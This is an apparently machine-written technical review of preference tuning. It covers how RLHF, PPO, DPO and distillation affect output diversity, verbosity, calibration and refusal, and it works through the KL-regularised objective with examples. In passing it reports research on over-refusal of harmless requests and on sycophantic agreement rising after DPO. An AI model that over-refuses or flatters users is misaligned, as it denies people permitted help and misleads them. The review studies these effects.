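# Which output changes come from preference tuning, and which from DPO, PPO, distillation or the training setup

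## The preference-tuning stage and the problem of attribution

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgments that one response is better than another. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Most chat assistants have gone through both stages. Researchers have reported that after preference tuning, models give less varied answers, are wordier, gauge their own accuracy less well and refuse more readily. The cause of each change is harder to establish, because a developer who adds preference tuning also adds new data, picks an algorithm and chooses numerical settings, and any of these could alter the output regardless of what the preferences were.

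### The case of text-davinci-002

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, published on 8 November 2022 by janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, described odd behaviour in OpenAI's text-davinci-002. It compared the model with davinci, the original GPT-3, which had only learned to predict the next token of ordinary text. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. It also answered the question "are bugs real?" with nearly the same paragraph every time, saying that there is no one answer, and it often put more than 99% probability on a single next token. Raising the temperature, a sampling setting that flattens the probabilities, did not restore the variety. Little changed at 1.4, and the text became incoherent at 1.9.

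The post's original title attributed these habits to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to write responses that score well with a second model trained on human judgments. Eleven days later janus withdrew the claim. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 not with RLHF but with a method called FeedME, which is SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. In a later forum thread, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, commenters argue over whether the company misled its readers. One of them denies that OpenAI explicitly lied but grants that a reader of the documentation could easily have taken text-davinci-002 for an RLHF model.

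The correction did not fully rule out RLHF as a cause. Jan Leike of OpenAI told a commenter that the highly rated samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few from base models, if any. If some of those earlier models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have picked up their habits by imitation. Leike did not specify how OpenAI had trained them. The original post also included Paul Christiano's recollection of a GPT model that OpenAI did train against a reward. It was tuned too hard for positive sentiment and steered every story to a wedding party. Similar symptoms had therefore appeared after both imitation and reinforcement learning.

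OpenAI did use RLHF on the next model, text-davinci-003. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post of 20 March 2023, tried the random-number prompts on that model and did not find the collapse to 97. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The post suggested that this was because RLHF penalizes drifting from the starting model, while ordinary fine-tuning usually does not.

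Commenters found weaknesses in this. The post had at first used davinci as the base model, but OpenAI had built both later models on code-davinci-002. The author added code-davinci-002 and reported that little changed, except that it never had by far the lowest entropy, as davinci had on one prompt. Another commenter argued that next-token entropy can miss similarities between whole texts, because a model can have many likely next words at every step and still end each story at the same wedding party. This commenter had found the poems of text-davinci-003 far more alike than those of text-davinci-002, and proposed comparing whole texts by embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. The author had already tried that and given up, because the embeddings put similar completions far apart. The author conceded in a note added after publication that OpenAI's GPT-4 report did show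 calibration getting worse with RLHF.

Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* found that outputs from text-davinci-003, the RLHF model, were about 65% longer than those from text-davinci-002 on identical prompts. Its one-sentence summaries averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002. Scale AI had supplied the human feedback for text-davinci-003, so it was not a neutral judge of quality, but a word count is hard to bias. The RLHF model was therefore less collapsed than text-davinci-002 on random numbers but much wordier on summaries. We can't confidently attribute either difference to RLHF because OpenAI did not publish the data behind the two models.

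### How a base model becomes a chat model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces the base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model on prompts with example responses, raising the probability of each token in the example given the tokens before it. The resulting model answers in the manner of the examples. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe the recipe OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models, with about 13,000 prompts for this step and about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and judge outputs.

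InstructGPT's preference stage used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learned from these rankings to give preferred responses higher scores. The SFT model then wrote responses to a further set of about 31,000 prompts, which carried no human labels. The reward model scored each response, and PPO moved the language model in small steps toward responses with high scores. A penalty kept it close to the reference model, the frozen SFT checkpoint from which the stage began. For the final InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues also mixed pretraining text into the PPO updates to repair drops in performance on standard benchmarks. Comparing these models with their SFT checkpoint therefore measures the combined effect of the reward and the pretraining text.

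Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use the reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that the objective behind RLHF can be rewritten as a simple classification loss on pairs of responses. DPO uses the reference model and a fixed set of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. The model writes no responses during training, so *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) classes DPO as offline. It classes PPO as on-policy, because PPO learns from responses that the model in training has just produced. The pairs in DPO can come from any source. Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling both responses from the reference model, but note that in practice one would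 like to reuse public datasets. If those datasets contain responses written by other models, DPO trains on them.

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher, either on the teacher's written responses or on its probabilities for each next token. In its simplest form, it is SFT on machine-written examples. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's at each token. The two forms may have different side effects. In a single run in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026), on-policy distillation barely changed the student's diversity. Distillation can also be part of a preference stage. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) built some of their preference pairs by using a larger model's response as the preferred one and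 the dataset's original response as the rejected one. A model trained on such pairs with DPO learns the teacher's style along with the preference.

The order and importance of these steps have changed. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe the shift from InstructGPT (SFT, reward model, PPO) to the open recipes of 2024, which used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR the reward comes from checking the answer, such as whether a sum is right, not from a preference judgment. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models for mathematics, code and other fields, then using them as teachers to train a single student by on-policy distillation. The term "chat model" therefore covers models trained in quite different ways, and in some of them preference tuning is a minor step or absent.

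### The four outcomes

Diversity is how much a model's responses differ when it answers the same prompt several times. Researchers measure differences in wording by counting distinct short runs of words, differences in meaning by the distance between embeddings, and differences in logic by using a classifier to check whether one response contradicts another. These measures can disagree, as the dispute over text-davinci-003 already suggested. Some also depend on length. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* points out that counts of distinct three-word runs do, because runs are more likely to repeat in a larger pool of text, so a model can look less diverse merely because its responses have become longer.

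Verbosity is the length of the response to a given prompt, in words or tokens. Length alone is not a fault, because a longer response may contain more of what the reader wanted. Scale AI, for example, judged that much of the extra text from text-davinci-003 was useful.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The confidence may be a number that the model states in words or a probability computed from its token probabilities. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

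ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. If a model gives 100 answers, all at 90% confidence, and 70 are right, its ECE is 0.2.

Refusal is declining to do what the user asks. Developers want models to refuse harmful requests. Over-refusal is refusing harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. A single "safety" score often combines both with other things, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a model refuses less.

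### Confounds, and three kinds of effect

A confound is a factor that changes along with the one under study and could produce the same result. Confounds have been common in research on output diversity. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, list earlier papers that attributed the loss of diversity in stories to DPO, in creative tasks to the reward step and in reasoning to SFT, without examining the role of the training data. They compared two lines of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Both lines go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data, and DPO removed far more diversity in one line than in the other. They acknowledge a confound in this comparison too. One line began its SFT from the other's finished SFT checkpoint, so the lines differ in their starting points as well as their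 data.

A change in output can be a stage effect, an algorithm effect or a setup effect. A stage effect appears whenever a developer optimises a preference signal, whatever the algorithm and setup. An algorithm effect appears with one algorithm and not with another when the data, the starting checkpoint and the drift from the reference model are comparable. A setup effect comes from the data, the starting checkpoint, the strength of the penalty on drift, the learning rate or the length of training.

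In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues trained one SFT checkpoint, Tülu 2 13B, with DPO and with PPO on the same preference datasets. The SFT checkpoint scored 91.8 on their safety measure, which averages results from ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, and XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests.

| Preference data | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
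| Chatbot Arena 2023 (votes by volunteers) | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF (human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness) | 93.4 | 92.8 |

Under DPO, switching between the Arena data and HH-RLHF moves the score by 26 points, which is a large setup effect. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the Arena volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers. The Arena set is also a third the size of HH-RLHF, so size may have contributed. The choice between DPO and PPO changes the score by 12 points on the Arena data and by less than one on HH-RLHF, so testing only one of these datasets would have given the wrong idea of how much PPO protects the score. With both algorithms, the score falls after training on the Arena data but not after training on HH-RLHF, so these results show no effect of the preference-tuning stage itself.

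Whether the 12 points are an algorithm effect in the strict sense depends on how far each model drifted from the reference model. Two runs can share a checkpoint and a dataset and still drift by very different amounts, even when both use DPO. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) compared pairs of runs in which one had a stronger drift penalty and a correspondingly lower learning rate. Their loss curves were almost indistinguishable, so the losses alone would not have revealed that their KL divergence from the reference model, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, differed by a factor of three to ten.

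### Three comparisons and the questions they answer

Most claims about preference tuning rest on one of three comparisons.

| Comparison | What differs between the models | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against chat model | SFT, preference tuning, any later reinforcement learning, all the data for these stages, often the prompt format | What did the whole of post-training change? |
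| SFT checkpoint against DPO checkpoint | One round of DPO, with its pairs and settings | What did this preference stage change, as the developer ran it? |
| DPO against PPO from one checkpoint, on the same data | The algorithm, and usually the drift | Does the choice of algorithm matter here? |

The easiest comparison, between a base model and its chat model, is also easy to misread because it combines the effects of several training stages. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) counted failures in 400 trials of a recall task on the public checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. The base model failed 194 times, the SFT checkpoint 58 times, the DPO checkpoint 49 times and the final model 48 times. Someone with only the first and last models would see 146 fewer failures and might credit preference tuning, although the count had already fallen by 136 by the end of SFT. The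 paper warns that contrasts between public checkpoints "do not isolate the effect of an individual training objective". Differences in prompt format can also affect the comparison. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), which sampled the same four stages of OLMo 2 to study variety, gave the base model plain text but gave the later checkpoints the prompt in their chat template.

Comparing the SFT checkpoint with the DPO checkpoint rules out SFT as the cause of a difference, but it doesn't separate the effect of the preference signal from the effect of the data that carries it. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on reasoning text from another model, Qwen3 32B, made the SFT model worse, while DPO on pairs that matched the same text with even poorer responses improved it. The DPO stage therefore introduced text from another model as well as a new kind of loss. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers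 with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7B Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, meaning assent to what the user says because the user says it, more than doubled after DPO. When the researchers trained the SFT checkpoint on only one part of the pairs at a time, the pairs that a GPT model had judged led to a lower rate than those that matched good responses with deliberately weak ones. It is therefore fair to say that DPO made the released model more sycophantic, but this is a poor guide to what DPO would do with other pairs.

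Training with DPO and PPO from the same checkpoint on the same data, as Ivison and colleagues did, controls for the most variables. However, PPO trains the model on responses it generates during training, while DPO uses stored ones. This difference is inherent to the algorithms, so matching the datasets cannot remove it. The comparison also doesn't show changes that both algorithms cause. If DPO and PPO each cut a model's diversity by a third, there would be no difference between them, and the loss would be visible only in a comparison with the SFT checkpoint they both started from.

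## What the shared objective implies, and how much depends on KL strength

DPO and PPO can cause the same change in a model because, in theory, they both aim for a model that earns high reward without moving far from the reference model. The best solution has an exact formula, so we can work out which changes in output follow from the goal itself and which depend on the rewards, the reference model and the settings.

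### The objective and its optimum

Let π(y|x) be the probability that a model gives response y to prompt x, let r(x,y) be the reward of that response, and let π_ref be the reference model. In the form that Rafailov and colleagues use, the objective is to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The second is the penalty on drift, where

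KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) × log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

and the sum runs over all possible responses. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The sum weights each response by how often the new model gives it. This direction of the divergence, called reverse KL, therefore makes it expensive to give responses that the reference model hardly ever gives, and fairly cheap to drop responses that it does give. The coefficient β sets the price of drift. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it also preserves variety by preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers.

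To find the optimum, divide the objective by β and put both terms under one sum:

−Σ π(y|x) × log [π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β))]

The values in the inner denominator do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, Z(x), gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective divided by β now equals log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*). Z(x) does not depend on the trained model, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is at its maximum when π equals π*. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, part of an online course on post-training, calls π* the "reward-tilted reference". It is the reference model with the probability of each response multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

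Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The table gives their rewards and their probabilities under the reference model and under the optimal policy for two values of β.

| | Reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.925 |
| Response B | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.075 |
| Response C | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.0001 |
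| Average reward | | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Entropy (nats) | | 1.03 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| KL from reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.035 | 0.46 |

With β at 1, the model shifts slightly toward A, and its entropy falls by 12%. With β at 0.1, it gives A more than nine times in ten, and its entropy falls by 74%. Only β differs between the two cases; the rewards and the reference model are the same. Someone who compared only the finished models might wrongly conclude that they came from different preference-tuning methods, one safe for diversity and the other harmful.

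### What the optimum does and does not predict

Lowering β raises both the average reward at the optimum and the divergence from the reference model, unless all responses have the same reward. This holds whatever the reward measures, so concentration on higher-reward responses follows from the objective itself.

Optimising this objective usually reduces variety, but not always. If the rewards in the example are reversed, so that A earns 0.2 and C earns 1.0, the optimal probabilities at β = 1 are about 0.34, 0.37 and 0.30. The entropy is 6% higher than in the reference model, because the reward favours a response that the reference model gave less often. At β = 0.1 the model concentrates on C, and its entropy falls by 55%. A weak enough penalty reduces variety whenever a single response has the highest reward, while a moderate penalty can reduce or increase it.

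The objective does not inherently favour longer or shorter outputs. If A, B and C are 100, 200 and 300 words long, the original rewards and β = 0.1 reduce the average length from 170 words to 108. If the lengths of A and C are swapped, the average rises from 230 words to 292. Refusals likewise become more or less common depending on whether raters prefer them to answers on a given kind of prompt. When models from many developers all become wordier, the KL-penalised objective alone cannot explain it, so the explanation has to include something that their rewards or training procedures have in common.

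### How DPO reaches the same optimum

DPO does without a reward model by running the formula for the optimum backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β × log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β × log Z(x)

So the reward for a response can be expressed through how much more likely the tuned model is than the reference model to give it. In practice nobody can compute Z(x), which is a sum over every possible response. But preferences depend only on differences in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard formula for paired comparisons, the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The term with Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels.

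The three-response example confirms this. At β = 0.1, the rewritten reward of A is 0.1 × log(0.925/0.5), or about 0.06, and that of B is 0.1 × log(0.075/0.3), or about −0.14. They differ by 0.2, as the original rewards do. At β = 1, the rewritten rewards are about 0.18 and −0.02, which also differ by 0.2.

DPO then adjusts the model so that these rewritten rewards fit the recorded preferences. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, its loss is

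−log σ(β × log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β × log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

averaged over the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model, apart from a constant for each prompt that affects neither the preferences nor the optimum. For DPO and PPO to end up at the same model, however, three further conditions must hold.

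The preferences must fit the Bradley-Terry model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, describes two ways human judgments depart from it. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Raters also disagree with one another, and a single score averages over their differences. PPO has the same weakness when its reward model is fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula, as it usually is.

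The pairs must also cover the responses that matter. Suppose the dataset compares A with B many times but never includes C, the worst response. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of A to B. A model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.925, 0.075 and nearly zero fits the data exactly as well as one that gives them 0.0925, 0.0075 and 0.90, although the second model writes C nine times in ten. The second model's KL from the reference model is 1.17 nats, compared with 0.46 for the first. PPO would correct this, because the model would write C during training and receive a low reward for it. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues that DPO needs data covering whatever any candidate model might write, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of what the optimal model writes.

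Finally, the model must be flexible enough to represent the optimum, and training must reach it. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum. A real run stops after one or a few passes over the data, so the formula gives the direction the model moves in rather than where it ends up.

### The argument that common settings aim at a narrow target

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that researchers have been wrong to treat the loss of diversity as a malfunction of training. In their view, the usual settings define an optimum that is already narrow, so even perfect optimisation with unlimited data would produce a model with little variety. Their argument rests on the ratio between two responses at the optimum, from which Z(x) again cancels:

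log [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β

When the reference model gives two responses equally often, a small difference in reward has an exponential effect on their relative probabilities. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the reward difference is 0.1 and β is 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used. The higher-reward response is then e^100 times as likely as the other, a factor of more than 10^43. The model would practically never produce the other response, even if a reader could hardly see a difference in quality.

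When two responses have equal rewards, the last term is zero, and the optimum keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model. Equal rewards are common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1. If the reference model gives one correct answer a thousand times as often as another, so does the optimum, whatever the value of β.

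When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more likely at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, in which the reference model strongly favours the lower-reward response. The two are equally likely when β is about 0.132, and at any larger β the lower-reward response is more likely. Two models trained on identical rewards could therefore show opposite preferences if their β values are on opposite sides of this threshold.

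Replacing reverse KL with forward KL, as is often suggested, reduces the concentration at a given β but doesn't prevent it. Forward KL penalises a model for dropping things that the reference model does. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the textbook descriptions of reverse KL as "mode-seeking" (settling on one peak of the target) and forward KL as "mass-covering" apply to models too simple to match the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A language model is far more flexible. The paper derives a different optimum for the forward penalty, π_ref(y|x) × β / (Λ − r(x,y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-response example with β = 0.1, this gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.86, 0.12 and 0.02. C is more likely than under reverse KL, where it almost vanishes, but A still dominates. With β at 0.001, A has more than 99%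 under either penalty.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), the conference version, states in its abstract that the objective causes collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". If so, much of the narrowing would come from the preference-tuning stage, and switching between algorithms that share the objective would not remove it. The mathematics supports this for the optimum when β is small relative to the differences in reward, but the experiments are less straightforward.

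In one of them, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the model had favoured before training. The formula explains only part of this. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so a model that sometimes answered 2 should still do so, and no run should settle on 2 alone. A likely explanation is that every mixture of 1s and 2s earns the same average reward, so when chance shifts the model toward one answer, only the weak KL penalty pulls it back. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximising expected reward, and describes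 the KL penalty as only opposing that pressure and needing careful tuning to do so.

In a second experiment, closer to ordinary preference tuning, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model. They used GRPO and RLOO, two reinforcement-learning algorithms that compare each response with others to the same prompt. Diversity of meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19 with both. The number of functionally distinct responses went from 4.01 to 3.96 with GRPO and 3.88 with RLOO, well within the margin of error, and the diversity of word sequences rose. Apparently, a training run of practical length doesn't always produce a narrow model, even when the objective's optimum is narrow.

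GX-Chen and colleagues also changed the target, adjusting the rewards so that all responses above a quality threshold are equally likely at the optimum. In the number task, many runs then gave 1s and 2s in nearly equal shares. In the chat task, the version with forward KL raised the count of distinct responses to 4.62 but left diversity of meaning at 0.193, no better than ordinary training. The choice of target matters, but the benefit was far more consistent in the simpler number task.

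### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) make a related argument about raters who disagree in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. If 51% of raters prefer one response to a prompt and 49% prefer another, a model trained purely to maximise reward would give the majority's choice every time. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a tuned model virtually disregards the minority's preference.

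The KL penalty prevents this only in part. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the optimal policy's odds between two responses equal the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' preference odds raised to the power 1/β. If the reference model gives both responses equally often, a response that 51% of raters prefer makes up 51% of the pair's outputs when β is 1, 60% when β is 0.1, and 98% when β is 0.01. Larger majorities are amplified much more. If three in four raters prefer a response, the preference odds are 3 to 1, and at β = 0.1 the reference odds are multiplied by 3^10, or 59,049.

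The reference model also distorts the result. Xiao and colleagues show that even with β at 1 and a reward model that represents human preferences perfectly, the tuned model reproduces those preferences only if the reference model gives the responses equal probability. In the three-response example, the rewards imply that 55% of raters prefer A to B. When the reference model gives either A or B, it gives A 62.5% of the time, and the optimum at β = 1 raises this to 67%. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model often gave one response in the pair nearly all the probability, while the preferences implied by the reward model were much closer to even. They suspect that differences in length are part of the reason, because each additional token lowers a response's probability.

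Their remedy replaces the pull toward the reference model with a bonus for entropy, so that the optimum matches the raters' preferences. Applied directly, this produced gibberish. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, which is lower for more fluent text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. This shows that the reference term protects much of a model's fluency. A version that keeps the reference penalty for improbable responses produced readable text. It reduced the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, so more than half of the mismatch remained.

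Whether a model should match the distribution of preferences depends on the question. If a user asks for a drink suggestion, answering "tea" as often as people prefer tea seems reasonable, and concentrating on one answer is a fault. Rafailov and colleagues give an opposite example, a misconception that half the population believes. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers, so the purpose of training is to concentrate the answers on the correct one.

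Raheja and Pochhi attribute mode collapse to overly strong KL penalties. This conflicts with the formula, under which a stronger penalty brings the model closer to the reference model. It also conflicts with their own explanation of preference collapse, which they attribute to missing or weak regularisation. A strong penalty can preserve narrowness that SFT has already produced, but it cannot create narrowness at the optimum.

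### Why equal β does not mean equal drift

β sets how strongly the shared objective penalises a model for moving away from the reference model. It doesn't measure how far the model has moved, though papers often report it as if it did. Researchers measure that distance after training as the realised KL, which depends on β and several other factors, some of which differ between DPO and PPO.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. The optimum depends on r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. In PPO, the rewards come from a separate model or a rule, and a β of 0.1 constrains the model less if scores range from −10 to 10 than if they range from 0 to 1. DPO has no external scores. Its implied rewards are on the scale of the Bradley-Terry model, where a difference of 1 means that 73% of raters prefer the better response. Setting β to 0.1 in both algorithms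 therefore gives the same optimum only if PPO's rewards are on that scale too.

During training, PPO penalizes the model for drift on the responses it is currently writing, while DPO has no separate penalty term. DPO's β multiplies a difference between log-ratios on stored pairs, and the loss depends only on the product. A difference of 20 with β at 0.1 therefore gives the same loss as a difference of 2 with β at 1, but the first model's log-ratios have moved ten times as far apart. This is why the matched DPO runs described earlier could have almost the same loss curves and very different KL.

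DPO can also lack a finite optimum. Most datasets record only one judgment per pair, so the preferred response wins 100% of the time in the data. The model can then always lower the loss further by widening the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. How wide the gap becomes depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and how strongly other pairs counteract it. Raheja and Pochhi describe this as DPO's tendency to overfit when preferences are deterministic.

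In reinforcement learning, the KL starts at zero whatever β is, then grows at a speed that depends on the learning rate. Lambert shows a public run in which OLMo 2 7B was trained by GRPO with β set to 0, so no penalty limited the drift. Over about a million responses, the reward climbed while the KL rose and then fluctuated. Implementations add further variation, because published algorithms differ in the direction of the KL, how they normalise it and how they estimate it from samples (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*).

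Early RLHF dealt with this by controlling the KL itself. According to Lambert, the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target KL and adjusted β during training by at most 2% per update, raising it when the model had drifted too far and lowering it when it had not drifted far enough. Runs with different random seeds then ended with about the same drift, which made them comparable. Developers have since returned to a small fixed β, or to no KL penalty in many recipes for reasoning. Lambert lists the GLM-5 and Kimi models among recent systems trained without a penalty. Comparing such models by their β tells us very little, so a fair test of the algorithms has to match runs on realised KL.

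Even a low realised KL can be misleading. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, with many combinations of settings. It compared DPO with LN-DPO, which divides each log-ratio by the response length, and with SimPO, which has no reference model. The DPO runs used five values of β from 0.01 to 0.5, several learning rates, and one or three passes over the data. The study trained on one safety dataset and tested on prompts from another.

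In the best run of each method, DPO drifted furthest from the SFT model, with a KL of 55.0, compared with about 41 for LN-DPO and 44 for SimPO. SimPO drifted less than DPO even though its loss doesn't refer to the SFT model. Part of the reason may be that its responses were 23% shorter and so had fewer tokens over which to accumulate KL. Across the top 10% of runs, however, Ahrabian and colleagues found that DPO had the lowest KL, because many of its runs had failed to learn anything beyond the SFT model. The KL figures alone could therefore make DPO look like the gentler method. The study covers one model and one pair of datasets, but in any study a method can show little drift and few side effects because its models failed to learn.

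### Other divergences

If reverse KL is partly responsible for the side effects, a different penalty might reduce them. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2023) extends DPO to f-divergences, a family of measures that includes forward KL, reverse KL and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is a compromise between the two. For each divergence, the extended method, f-DPO, writes the reward as a function of the ratio between the tuned and reference models' probabilities, as DPO does, so training still needs only preference pairs.

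Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, was trained on the HH-RLHF preference data, then sampled 25 times for each test prompt. The α-divergences in the table lie between reverse KL (α = 0) and forward KL (α = 1). The last column gives the share of two-word sequences that are distinct.

| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (ordinary DPO) | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
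| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Wang and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between alignment and diversity that developers can adjust through their choice of divergence. But if accuracy here means picking the preferred response of a pair, guessing would give 50%, so the model trained with forward KL had learned little about the preferences. That may be why it stayed diverse, much as the failed DPO runs of Ahrabian and colleagues kept a low KL. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the divergences at equal accuracy, for instance by lowering β for forward KL. The Jensen-Shannon result is more persuasive because accuracy hardly changed, but the gain in diversity was also small.

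Xiao and colleagues show that no f-divergence removes the reference model's influence on the optimum. The mismatch with human preferences persists with any divergence other than reverse KL, even when β is 1 and the reference model is indifferent. But Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers working on verifiable rewards have neglected these other divergences as a way to prevent loss of diversity.

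Wang and colleagues also proved that the ECE of one model can exceed that of another by at most 2 × √(2 × KL), averaged over prompts. So if the reference model is well calibrated and the tuned model stays very close to it, the tuned model must be fairly well calibrated too. The bound is loose. If the KL is the same for every prompt, the bound reaches 1, the maximum possible ECE, at 0.125 nats. For the three-response example, it is 0.53 at β = 1, which is already a very large error, and 1.93 at β = 0.1, which is too high to rule out any ECE. It is also only an upper limit, so it does not imply that drift makes calibration worse.

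The choice between the preferred and the rejected response was treated as a yes-or-no prediction, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was tracked during training. This was done with the KL penalty strength, β, set to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. The error grew as training went on, and a higher β limited its growth, so at least the size of the change in calibration on this task depended on the training setup.

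Wang and colleagues then compared f-DPO with PPO on a simpler task, in which GPT-2 large learned to write positive film reviews. DPO obtained more reward at the same divergence, even though PPO trained directly on the scores used for the evaluation. For reverse KL, the optimum π* has by definition the highest average reward that any model can reach at its KL. The PPO runs obtained less reward than DPO at the same KL, so at least the PPO runs had not reached the optimum that both algorithms share in theory.

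## Where DPO and PPO differ in practice

DPO and PPO have the same optimum in theory, but real training runs stop before reaching it, so the final model also depends on the path training took. The two algorithms differ in almost every part of a training step, and some of these differences concern the data more than the loss.

### One training step of each

A PPO step starts with only a prompt, and the model in training writes a response. The reward for that response is the reward model's score minus the penalty for drift. Another network, the critic, estimates the reward the model would normally get on that prompt. PPO makes the response more probable if its reward is above this estimate and less probable if it is below. PPO also clips its objective, which stops a single update from moving the model far from its previous version (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference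 Optimization*). The updated model then writes the next response.

A DPO step starts with a stored prompt, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, and the model writes nothing. The DPO loss is −log σ(m), where the margin m is β times the amount by which the log-ratio of y_w exceeds that of y_l. The update moves the model's parameters in the direction

β × σ(−m) × [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

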